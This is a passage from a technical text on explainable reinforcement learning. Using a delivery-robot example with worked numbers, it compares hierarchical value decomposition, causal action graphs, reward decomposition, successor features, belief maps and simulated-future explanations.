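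Changing the parcel output from 0.91 to 0.99 by hand can expose this. Both values mean "yes", so the action should stay the same. Rounding all outputs to 0 or 1 would prevent this leak, but $f$ would no longer receive information about how certain the prediction is. Ye and colleagues freeze $g$ while $f$ learns from rewards, so the rewards cannot push hidden information into the concepts. Accidental differences between outputs may remain, and $f$ could still use them if it receives the unrounded values. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that when a network computes an explicit contribution for each feature, those contributions may reflect spurious correlations without further constraints.

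### Subtasks with their own values

People often describe behaviour as a sequence of stages, such as walking to the customer and then handing over the parcel. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), divides the value function in the same way. The programmer breaks the task into named subtasks, which can have subtasks of their own, down to single actions. If subtask $i$ calls the child $a$ in state $s$, then

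$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

The first term is the return the agent expects to collect while the child runs. The second, the completion term, is the discounted return it expects to collect after the child finishes and before $i$ ends.

Suppose the delivery robot's main task, "deliver", can call "walk the road", which ends at R2, or "walk to the bridge", which ends at B:

- **Road:** the child's value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 and the completion term is 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, which gives 5.39.
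- **Bridge:** the child's value is −1 and the completion term is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which gives 4.4.

The walk by road earns 0.9 less reward, but what follows is worth 1.89 more. This correctly explains the gap of 0.99, and it refers to stages of the job instead of single moves. But the fall is still hidden in the 5.4, and it would stay hidden if "cross the bridge" were a separate subtask.

With more levels, the value becomes a longer sum. In Taxi, suppose that every action costs 1, a completed trip pays 20 and there is no discounting. The passenger is waiting one square north of the taxi, and the destination is seven moves from there. The value of driving north is then

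$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{drive north}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{finish reaching passenger}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{finish pick-up}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{finish trip}} = 10.$$

The 12 is the reward of 20 minus 1 for each of the seven moves and 1 for dropping off the passenger. The separate terms show how much return the agent expects at each stage of the plan, which the total of 10 does not.

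The programmer defines the stages, and the agent learns their values. Dietterich notes that defining subgoals limits the policies the agent has to consider. This can speed up learning but can also exclude the best policy. If the programmer had provided only "walk to the bridge", the robot would have learned the correct value of 4.4 but never discovered the road.

Dietterich offers a partial remedy, in which the agent uses its learned values to compute a better policy that no longer has to follow the hierarchy. But those values describe the old policy, so an explanation based on them may underestimate what the improved agent will achieve.

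### Graphs whose arrows are actions

MAXQ names the stages of a plan but not the things an action changes. An action influence model represents those things as named variables in a graph, where each arrow is labelled with an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built such a graph for an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The graph has four actions and nine variables, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks and army units. Arrows labelled "train units" lead from depots and barracks to army units, because both affect how much the army grows when the agent trains units. Variables with no outgoing arrows, such as destroyed enemy buildings, represent the agent's rewards.

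A person draws the graph, but the strength of each influence comes from data. During training, a regression model learns to predict each variable from the variables that point to it, with a separate equation for each action.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", one starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. This chain goes from supply depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings. When a chain has many steps, Madumal and colleagues include only its beginning and end to keep the answer short.

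The question "why not build barracks?" requires a comparison:

1. The chain for the rejected action runs from barracks to army units to the same rewards.
2. The current state has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units.
3. The equations are used to simulate a state in which building barracks would be the best choice. This state has 3 supply depots and is otherwise the same.
4. Only the number of depots differs between the two states, so the explanation contrasts 1 with 3.

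A template turns this into the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The explanation leaves out the 3, which is perhaps the most useful part of the result because it lets the person see when the answer would change.

This procedure doesn't use the agent's Q-values. *Distal Explanations* therefore objects that the equations describe the environment instead of the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. If the agent built a depot only because of an error in its Q-values, the graph would still provide a sensible reason for building it.

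The distal explanation model addresses this by adding a decision tree that imitates the agent's choices. To keep explanations short, the tree has only as many leaves as there are actions. In the StarCraft example, it predicts a supply depot if the agent has at most 5 army units and more than 2 barracks. Suppose the agent has 3 barracks, builds a depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The method changes the number of barracks to 1.99, just below the tree's threshold, and the prediction changes to "build barracks". Since the number of barracks also lies on the causal chain for that action, the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99, meaning that the agent already had enough barracks. The method leaves out any variable that appears in the tree but not on the chain, treating it as causally irrelevant.

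The model also predicts which later action the current one makes possible, using a recurrent neural network trained on sequences of the agent's actions. An explanation for training marines can then mention that the marines make an attack possible. The researchers included this prediction because people often mentioned a later action when they explained the agent's behaviour in their own words.

To check how closely the tree follows the agent, they measured how often it predicted the agent's next action, and compared it with the most accurate version of the equations:

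| Task | Best equations | Small tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree was more accurate in every task, but in LunarLander it still failed to predict the agent's action more than a quarter of the time. In those cases, the path through the tree cannot explain the agent's choice because it leads to a different action. Trees of unlimited size were hardly better overall, and in StarCraft they were worse.

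Both methods depend on a hand-drawn graph. Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of each influence is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the assumptions can be tested with data. But the regression only fits the arrows in the graph and cannot add a variable the designer forgot. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests extending the approach to continuous tasks and adapting explanations to what the user already knows.

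Suppose the designer of the delivery robot's graph includes a variable for "parcel delivered" but none for "robot fallen". The equations would correctly show that the road always leads to a delivery and the bridge does so only 90% of the time. The model's explanation for avoiding the bridge would then be that the road makes delivery more likely. This is true, but it cannot be the whole reason, because if the lower chance of delivery were the bridge's only disadvantage, the bridge would be worth 6.2 and the robot would have taken it.

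## Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

The delivery robot's designer named three types of reward: +10 for delivering the parcel, −20 for damage from a fall, and −1 for the energy used in each move. Ordinary Q-learning adds these together before the agent learns from them, so the agent sees only an unlabelled total. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-function for each type of reward and takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

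### One Q-function for each type

After every move, the agent receives a list of rewards (a reward vector) with one entry $R_c(s,a)$ for each type $c$. The entries add up to the ordinary reward. The component $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the Q-value for rewards of type $c$ alone. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages,

$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)\quad\text{implies}\quad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a).$$

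For the road, the energy component is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. For the bridge, the damage component is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−20) = −1.8. The full division is:

| | Delivery | Damage | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8.1 | 0 | −2.71 | 5.39 |
| Bridge | 8.1 | −1.8 | −1.9 | 4.4 |
| Road minus bridge | 0 | +1.8 | −0.81 | +0.99 |

The last row shows the bystander that the robot chooses the road to avoid damage, even though the road takes more energy than the bridge. Dietterich's subtasks divided the same Q-values by stage of the job, so the fall was hidden in the value of everything after the first stage.

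### From easier learning to explanation

Researchers first divided rewards to make learning easier. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) gave each type of reward to a separate subagent with its own Q-function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum. In some tasks, each subagent can work with a much smaller set of states and actions than the whole agent would need.

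Neural networks can benefit in the same way. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a DQN that has a separate set of outputs, or head, for each reward component. In one task, an agent collects fruit on a grid with ten possible fruit locations. The total value depends on all the fruit, but the value of a single fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there. With ten heads, the agent learned clearly better than an ordinary DQN with the same network.

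Their Ms. Pac-Man agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. It was given substantial help, including the position of every object and nearly 1,800 small predictions about reaching particular places in the mazes. The object positions alone don't explain the result, because an ordinary actor-critic agent that received them scored only 2,423.

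An early version of this agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, their values were too small to outweigh the values for avoiding ghosts, so the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the values for scoring points to between 0 and 1 and changed the weight of a ghost from −1,000 to −10. The agent then played better, but its total Q-value no longer predicted how many points it would score. Such changes are acceptable when the decomposition is used only for learning, since only the score matters, but an explanation needs components that measure what their names suggest.

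Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues applied this idea to explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Many designers already write rewards as sums of named parts. Their example is an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth.

### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last row of the delivery table a reward difference explanation (RDX). For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, it lists

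$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

for every type $c$. Positive entries are reasons for $a_1$ and negative entries are reasons against it. An RDX is sound by construction. It can also be long, since an agent with ten types of reward needs ten bars to compare two actions.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the reasons needed to establish which action has the higher value. One can find it as follows:

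1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the disadvantage $d$ that the chosen action has to overcome.
2. Take the positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$. These are the reasons in favour, MSX⁺.
3. Add up MSX⁺ again without its smallest member, and call the result $v$.
4. Take the negative differences, largest first, until their total size exceeds $v$. These are the reasons against, MSX⁻, and they show why every member of MSX⁺ is necessary.

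For the robot, $d$ is 0.81. Damage contributes 1.8, which is more than $d$, so MSX⁺ contains only damage. Without damage, $v$ is 0 and the energy difference would be enough to favour the bridge, so MSX⁻ contains energy.

When there are more components, an MSX can leave some out. Suppose five components differ by +5, +4, +2, −6 and −1. The disadvantage is 7, so MSX⁺ consists of +5 and +4. The +5 alone would not outweigh the −6, so MSX⁻ consists of the −6. The explanation drops the +2 and the −1. However, the three components it keeps add up to 3, while the difference between the Q-values is 4. An MSX therefore proves which action has the higher value, but not by how much. If no component favours the rejected action, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that the chosen action is at least as good on every component.

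Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, use a version that gives only the reasons in favour. Their agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. The agent has nine types of reward, one for lightning and one for each fruit location. In one state, one fruit was enough to explain why the agent preferred going right to going left, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Explaining why the agent preferred right to up took three fruits, with a combined advantage of 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. One type of reward was enough for the vast majority of action pairs.

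Explanations are this short partly because they compare only two actions. Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a stricter version in 2009, in which an explanation had to prove that the chosen action was better than every alternative. If each alternative is worse for a different reason, the explanation has to include all of those reasons.

### Which future action the components assume

A component's target includes its value in the next state, which depends on what the agent does there. In the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), each component assumes the next action that is best for itself:

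$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a').$$

At S, the delivery component is 8.1 for both actions, the damage component is highest for the road (0), and the energy component is highest for the bridge (−1.9). These maxima add up to 6.2, but neither route has that expected return, because the robot can't take both the road to avoid damage and the bridge to save energy.

This cannot affect the choice at S, because the robot makes no further decisions after it. It can affect an earlier choice. Suppose the robot starts at a depot one move before S, where it can also hand the parcel to a courier for a reward of 4, which ends the run. For moving on to S, the components would be:

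| Component | Each assumes its own best action | All assume the road |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Damage | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | −2.71 | −3.44 |
| Total | 4.58 | 3.85 |

With separate maxima, the robot would move on to S, although the courier is the better choice. Better training would not help, because the sum of the separate maxima is too high even when every component is exact:

$$\sum_c\max_a Q_c(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

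Russell and Zimdars warned in 2003 that subagents which run Q-learning separately produce suboptimal behaviour overall. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that their target was generally not optimal, and accepted this because the values were easier to learn. In the fruit task, their agent did best when each head predicted the result of moving at random, rather than the result of taking the actions that head valued most. The heads' predictions then add up to the correct Q-value for moving at random, which isn't the policy the agent follows.

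Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule that they call decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. It first finds the next action that is best for the total and then uses that action for every component:

$$a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a'),\qquad y_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+).$$

They prove that when a table is trained this way, the total and the components converge to the correct values under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. RD², a later method from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), also chooses the next action by the total.

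When two routes have equal value, the components still depend on how the robot breaks the tie. If the penalty for a fall were 9 instead of 20, the road and the bridge would both be worth 5.39. The total for moving on from the depot would then be 3.85 either way, but its damage component would be 0 if the robot chose the road and −0.73 if it chose the bridge. Yau and colleagues found the same ambiguity in ordinary Q-values, but here the components show which route the robot would take.

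Russell and Zimdars recommended Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes. All components then describe the same behaviour, including the random actions of training. If the robot takes the bridge on 5% of its training visits to S, the damage component for moving on from the depot will be 0.9 × 0.05 × (−1.8) = −0.08. An explanation would include a risk of damage that disappears once the robot stops exploring.

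### Errors that the components exposed

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three rules in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the true components. The networks trained with drQ and with Sarsa learned the best policy, and their components were close to the true ones. The HRA agent did badly, and when it stood directly below a treasure worth 15, it kept walking into a wall until the run ended.

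The components explained this behaviour. The treasure component was about right for every action, but the gold component predicted extra reward for every action except going up to the treasure, which ends the run before the agent can collect the gold. For bumping into the wall, the treasure component was calculated as if the agent would go for the treasure next, and the gold component as if it would go for the gold. The wall therefore had a higher total Q-value than the treasure, as if the agent could do both.

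The bars accurately explained the HRA agent's choice, since the agent compared their sums, but they were wrong about what would happen next. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed such bars to people in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and also trained each head with its own maximum. They describe reward decomposition as faithful to the agent's decision model. That is true of the choice, but it doesn't guarantee that any single course of action would produce the rewards in the bars.

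For Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the reward into eight components, including fuel, crashing, landing safely and several shaping rewards for flying well. The drQ agent learned to land reliably. But near the landing pad, the MSX consisted of shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, although one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most there. The rewards for the real goal hardly influenced the agent's decisions.

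Potential-based shaping could not have had this effect, because it shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state equally. With Φ(S) = 6, the delivery robot would have a shaping component of −6 for both the road and the bridge. Each action would have a large shaping bar, but the two would cancel out in the RDX. If shaping decides a comparison, either the shaping rewards are not potential-based or the network's estimates are inaccurate.

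Components can also reveal errors even when the true values are unknown. A penalty is never positive, so its correct Q-value can't be positive either. In Lunar Lander, the HRA network gave very large positive values to some penalties, including the one for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. Adam produced small positive values early in training, and bootstrapping amplified them. A single Q-value would have hidden the problem, because a correct total can be positive or negative.

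MacGlashan and Archer (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply this kind of diagnosis to actor-critic agents. They measure how much each component influences the policy, so a designer can find, for example, rewards that discourage exploration. They report that the decomposition does not reduce overall performance.

The rewards for single events can give a designer the wrong idea of an agent's priorities. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pacman, a normal pill was worth 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. Yet the agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them.

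### Components that the agent has to discover

All these methods need a designer to provide the reward for each type. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced R-Mask, which receives only the total reward and learns how to divide it. Several masks each select part of the information in the game screen, and a reward model predicts one share of the reward from each selection. Training pushes the shares to add up to the actual reward and the masks to be small and overlap little. The Q-function for each share then learns using the next action with the highest total Q-value, as in drQ.

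They tested it on Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent receives a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In a frame where the agent earned both rewards, the two learned shares were 0.827 and 0.199, close to the true amounts, although they sum to 1.026 rather than 0.95.

In another frame, the agent moved left when it could have moved left and struck at the same time:

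| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The gopher component accounts for the whole preference. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent is running to the hole to hit the gopher and fill the hole with one blow. They base this on the masks and the next frame, and they admit that some of their conclusions are subjective. The Q-values only partly support their explanation, because the ground component is slightly lower for the action that is supposed to earn both rewards.

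The researchers chose the names "gopher" and "ground" by looking at the finished masks and deciding what each one represented. Learned components therefore have the same problem as features found inside a network, because somebody has to interpret them and could be wrong.

The division worked less well in MsPacman, where the agent can eat ghosts only after it has eaten an energy pill. The masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike, and the predicted rewards for dots, which are worth 0.25 compared with 5 for a ghost, were inaccurate. Lu and colleagues also found that when the agent saw only the masked information, it chose the same action in 85% of cases in Gopher but only 66% in MsPacman.

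Even when the designer supplies the components, they don't show which parts of the input a prediction depends on. Lu and colleagues made a saliency map for the ground component of an agent that was given the true division of the reward. The map highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the agent has earned the reward.

### How the division shapes the explanation

A reward function has infinitely many decompositions, as van Seijen and colleagues point out, and the mathematics only requires the parts to add up to the total. The designer could divide the delivery robot's rewards in several sensible ways:

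| Types of reward | Road minus bridge | Reasons in favour (MSX⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, damage, energy | 0, +1.8, −0.81 | Damage |
| Gains, costs | 0, +0.99 | None needed |
| Delivery, lost parcel (−15), damaged robot (−5), energy | 0, +1.35, +0.45, −0.81 | Lost parcel |

The robot behaves identically in all three cases, and every RDX is sound. But the second division shows no disadvantage to the road, and with the third the robot seems to value the parcel more than itself. Dividing the fall into four equal penalties of 5 would give four differences of 0.45, of which the explanation would need two. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that separates rewards by sign, as the second division does. This can help learning but would merge damage and energy in an explanation.

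Some rewards can't be split into useful parts. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so decomposition would return the original Q-value. When the reward function is a program that combines several terms, a language model can save work by writing the code that separates them, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025).

One event can also affect several types of reward. The risk of a fall lowers the robot's Q-value by 1.8 through damage, but a fall also prevents a delivery. If the bridge were safe, the delivery component would be 9 instead of 8.1, so the risk lowers the Q-value by 2.7 in total. Similarly, lightning in Erwig and colleagues' task takes away only 1 point but ends the game, so most of its effect appears as a loss of fruit. A person who looked only at the lightning bar would greatly underestimate the danger. Septon and colleagues' highway agents had three components, all for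 positive rewards, and none for crashing, so the risk of a crash could show up only indirectly, for instance as lower values for lane changes and speed.

Finally, a component doesn't show when its reward will arrive or how likely it is, so you can't tell the road's delay from the bridge's risk when both delivery components are 8.1. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds the timing by splitting each component further by future time step.

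A component also doesn't show where the reward will arise. If the robot had to cross two icy bridges, a single damage component would cover both. The designer could give each bridge its own component, as van Seijen and colleagues did for the fruit locations, but the number of components would then grow with the number of places and objects. Ms. Pac-Man has more than 150 objects, so a full RDX with one component per object would need more than 150 bars.

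## Splitting a Q-value by the future states and features it counts on

Another way to split a Q-value is by the states the agent expects to visit. This would separate the effects of two icy bridges without requiring a reward component for each.

### Discounted visits and successor features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them, and used a navigation task to show how an agent can learn such a description. The result, the successor representation, describes each state by its discounted future visits:

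$$M^\pi(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s'\}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s'\}$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a certain visit in two steps adds 0.81 to the entry for that state, and a visit with probability 0.5 adds half as much. If the reward depends only on the state, multiplying each entry by the reward there and adding up the results gives $V^\pi(s)$. The entries also satisfy a Bellman equation of their own,

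$$M^\pi(s,s')=\mathbf{1}\{s=s'\}+\gamma\sum_{s''}P^\pi(s''|s)\,M^\pi(s'',s'),$$

where $P^\pi$ gives the transition probabilities under the policy, so an agent can learn them by bootstrapping.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this from states to features of any kind. It requires a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w$. The Q-value is then the same weighted sum of their discounted future totals:

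$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) points out, this separates Q-learning into the problems of predicting the features that will follow and estimating what each feature is worth.

For the delivery robot, the features could be moves, deliveries and falls, each counted on the move where it happens:

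| | Moves | Deliveries | Falls | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | +10 | −20 | |
| Road | 2.71 | 0.81 | 0 | 5.39 |
| Bridge | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 4.4 |

Multiplying each amount by its weight gives the energy, delivery and damage components of reward decomposition. Successor features keep the amounts separate from the weights, so an engineer can change a weight without retraining the robot. If the penalty for a fall were only 5, the bridge's value would be −1.9 + 8.1 − 0.45 = 5.75, and the robot should take it.

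The amounts are correct only for the policy that produced them. At the depot one move before S, for example, moving on is worth 3.85 if the robot then takes the road. If the penalty for falling were removed, the stored amounts would still give 3.85, because they include no falls, but a robot that switched to the bridge could expect 4.58. The amounts also depend on the environment's transitions, so *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats successor features from one environment as noisy measurements of those in another.

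### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues use the same idea to record what a Q-learning agent's values depend on. Because of value ambiguity, they collect this information during training. The agent keeps a belief map $H(s,a)$ for every state and action, with one entry for each pair of state and action that it might reach later. After every move, it finds the greedy next action $a^+$ and makes two updates with the same learning rate:

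$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^+)\big]$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)+\alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^+)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second update is the first with this map in place of the reward. Multiplying each entry of the belief map by the reward for that entry, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

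$$Q(s,a)=H(s,a)\cdot R.$$

The fully trained robot's map for the road has entries of 1 for S, 0.9 for R1 and 0.81 for R2. The rewards there are −1, −1 and 9, so multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives −1 − 0.9 + 7.29 = 5.39.

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the identity holds after every update, and not only at the end of training. At the start, all Q-values and all map entries are 0, so the identity is true. Now assume that it is true before some update. Multiplying the new map by $R$ gives

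$$(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)\cdot R+\alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R+\gamma H(s',a^+)\cdot R\big]=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a^+)\big],$$

which is the new Q-value. The same argument works for agents that learn from complete returns, and for double Q-learning with two maps.

The proof uses the zeros only to make the two tables agree at the start. If the engineer sets both Q-values at S to 6 and leaves the maps empty, then after one trip by road with α = 0.5 the Q-value is 2.5, while the map accounts for −0.5. The other 3 is left over from the starting value and corresponds to no future event, and it shrinks with further updates.

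The belief map also shows what the robot's early estimates for the road contained:

| Deliveries by road | Entry for S | Entry for R1 | Entry for R2 | Q(S, road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.975 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.101 | −0.414 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0.253 | 0.722 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.39 |

After two deliveries, the map still contains no visit to R2, so −0.975 is a correct sum over an incomplete future.

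The proof also assumes that each pair of state and action always brings the same reward. The move out of B breaks this rule, since it brings either +9 or −21. If the designer used the average of 6, the bridge's map would contain only the visits to S and B, and the fall would stay hidden. Yau and colleagues had the same problem in blackjack and solved it by adding separate states for the possible outcomes. With separate entries for "delivered" and "fallen", which count on the move that produces them, the robot's maps become:

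| Entry | Reward | Road | Bridge | Contribution to road minus bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving S | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| R2 | −1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Delivered | +10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fallen | −20 | 0 | 0.09 | +1.8 |
| Total | | 5.39 | 4.4 | +0.99 |

This is a sound explanation that shows both where the robot will go and what will happen there. If the road sometimes led to B but still had a Q-value of 5.39, its map would show the visits to B.

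As in reward decomposition, the two entries of 0.81 under "delivered" do not show that the road is slower and the bridge is riskier. A second set of maps, learned without discounting, would show the probabilities of delivery, 1 for the road and 0.9 for the bridge, but those maps would not add up to the agent's discounted Q-values.

### What the maps showed in trained agents

Blackjack is the best example of why the agent's expectations can matter more than a simulation. Yau and colleagues trained one agent on 500,000 games with an infinite deck. When the agent held 10 and the dealer showed 7, its map for drawing a card included further draws until the total was high. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as 10.

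The overcautious agent, which had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded moves, overestimated how often it would go over 21, even when it drew a card with a hand of 7 against the dealer's 5. No single card can take a 7 past 21, so the losses it expected had to come from later draws. An engineer who saw the map would know to look for a fault in the training data, whereas simulated games would show only the cautious play.

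In cartpole, two agents made opposite choices in the same state. The agent trained on complete returns chose to push the cart right, and its map for pushing left led towards the edges of the track. The Q-learning agent chose to push left, and its map showed danger on the right. Each map was consistent with its agent's Q-values. Yau and colleagues warn that an explanation of one agent may not apply to another, even if their training was similar.

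Because the taxi maps add up visits, they do not show the order of the visits or which ones belong together. Early in a trip, a map overlaid several possible routes, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the taxi progressed, the map narrowed to the shortest path. The maps also showed a second-best action that would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

For DQN agents, a second network has to learn the maps. Networks start with random weights, so the first step of the proof fails, and approximation errors can add further differences. The network's taxi maps were fuzzier than the exact ones but looked similar. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that such a map could lead people to misread an agent's intention, and then to make harmful corrections or blame the wrong party after an accident.

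Belief maps also require a lot of memory. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so a Q-table needs 3,000 entries, but a full set of belief maps needs 3,000 times 3,000, or 9 million. In cartpole, with the continuous state divided into 162 bins, the belief network had about 60 times as many weights as the DQN it explained. The paper suggests recording visits to human concepts instead of states, so that a chess program could explain a move by showing that it expects a pinned knight to result.

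### Simulating the future on request

An engineer with a simulator can avoid this extra work by generating a future only when someone asks for an explanation. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) assumes that people without training in reinforcement learning mostly want to know what an agent expects to happen and whether it considers that good or bad. The method simulates the consequences of the agent's choice and of the alternative the person has in mind, then describes both in familiar concepts.

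Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi write in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* that this simulation follows the most probable transition at each step. On the bridge, the simulated robot would deliver safely, with a return of 7.1. The road's return is only 5.39, so the explanation would make the robot's choice of the road look like a mistake. Repeated random simulations would include the falls, but *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* raises the more basic objection that the agent did not compute its preference from these simulations, so they cannot soundly explain it.

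Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, simulate a tree of possible futures instead of a single one. Their method, SPOT, works as follows:

1. Draw 100 actions at random from the agent's policy in the present state, and count how often each one comes up.
2. Simulate one next state for each action that came up.
3. Repeat this in every new state until the tree is three actions deep.
4. Compare the path with the most frequent actions to one that starts with the second most frequent action.

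SPOT was tested on a simulated road junction, where an agent chooses a traffic light setting every five seconds. A stationary vehicle blocked one lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent's input looked normal while a queue built up. During the blockage, SPOT recommended that the operator override one of the agent's decisions, because another setting led to shorter waits in the tree. At a later step it recommended trusting the agent. Shapley values for the same input could not show these consequences of choosing one setting over another.

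However, the blockage was part of the simulation that produced the tree. At a real junction, if the sensors missed an accident, someone would have to enter it into the simulator before SPOT could predict its effects. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested whether the explanations help operators make better decisions.

SPOT also suits value-based agents poorly, because they have no action probabilities. It has to create them, and does so by making each action's probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. At S, about 73 of the 100 draws would be the road and 27 the bridge, although the robot always takes the road. Doubling every reward would change the split to 88 and 12 without changing the robot's behaviour. Because SPOT simulates each action only once per state, nine out of ten trees would show the bridge leading to a safe delivery.

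### Using only a few categories

Tsuchiya and colleagues reduce the number of futures to consider by letting the user group possible next states. They train an extra network, called a state-wise critic, for each group. Each critic learns only from recorded transitions into its group, and uses the original agent's value estimates for everything after that. It therefore estimates an action's Q-value given that the next state is in its group. The critics can be trained after the agent, despite value ambiguity, because they learn from recorded transitions as well as from the agent's values.

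Four critics, one for each type of accident, were tested on an agent that distributes emergency power supplies among three areas before an accident. The agent's best plan sent 15 units to each area, and for this plan the critics' average differed from the agent's own Q-value by 3.5%.

A user might ask why the agent did not instead send 20 units to Area 1 and 10 to Area 3. The critics showed that this alternative would do better in Type 1 accidents, which affect Area 1, because 20 units cover the worst possible damage there. But 10 units cover only 100 megawatts in Area 3, which could lose up to 120 in a Type 3 accident and 150 in a Type 4 accident. The original Q-values showed that the agent's plan was better overall but did not show this trade-off.

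Training the agent together with the four critics took about five times as long as training the agent alone. The critics also split the Q-value only by the next state. When the delivery robot leaves S for the bridge, the next state is always B, so the critic for B would return the original 4.4. Two critics could separate the delivery, worth 9, from the fall, worth −21, only once the robot was at B, where it would have no choice left.

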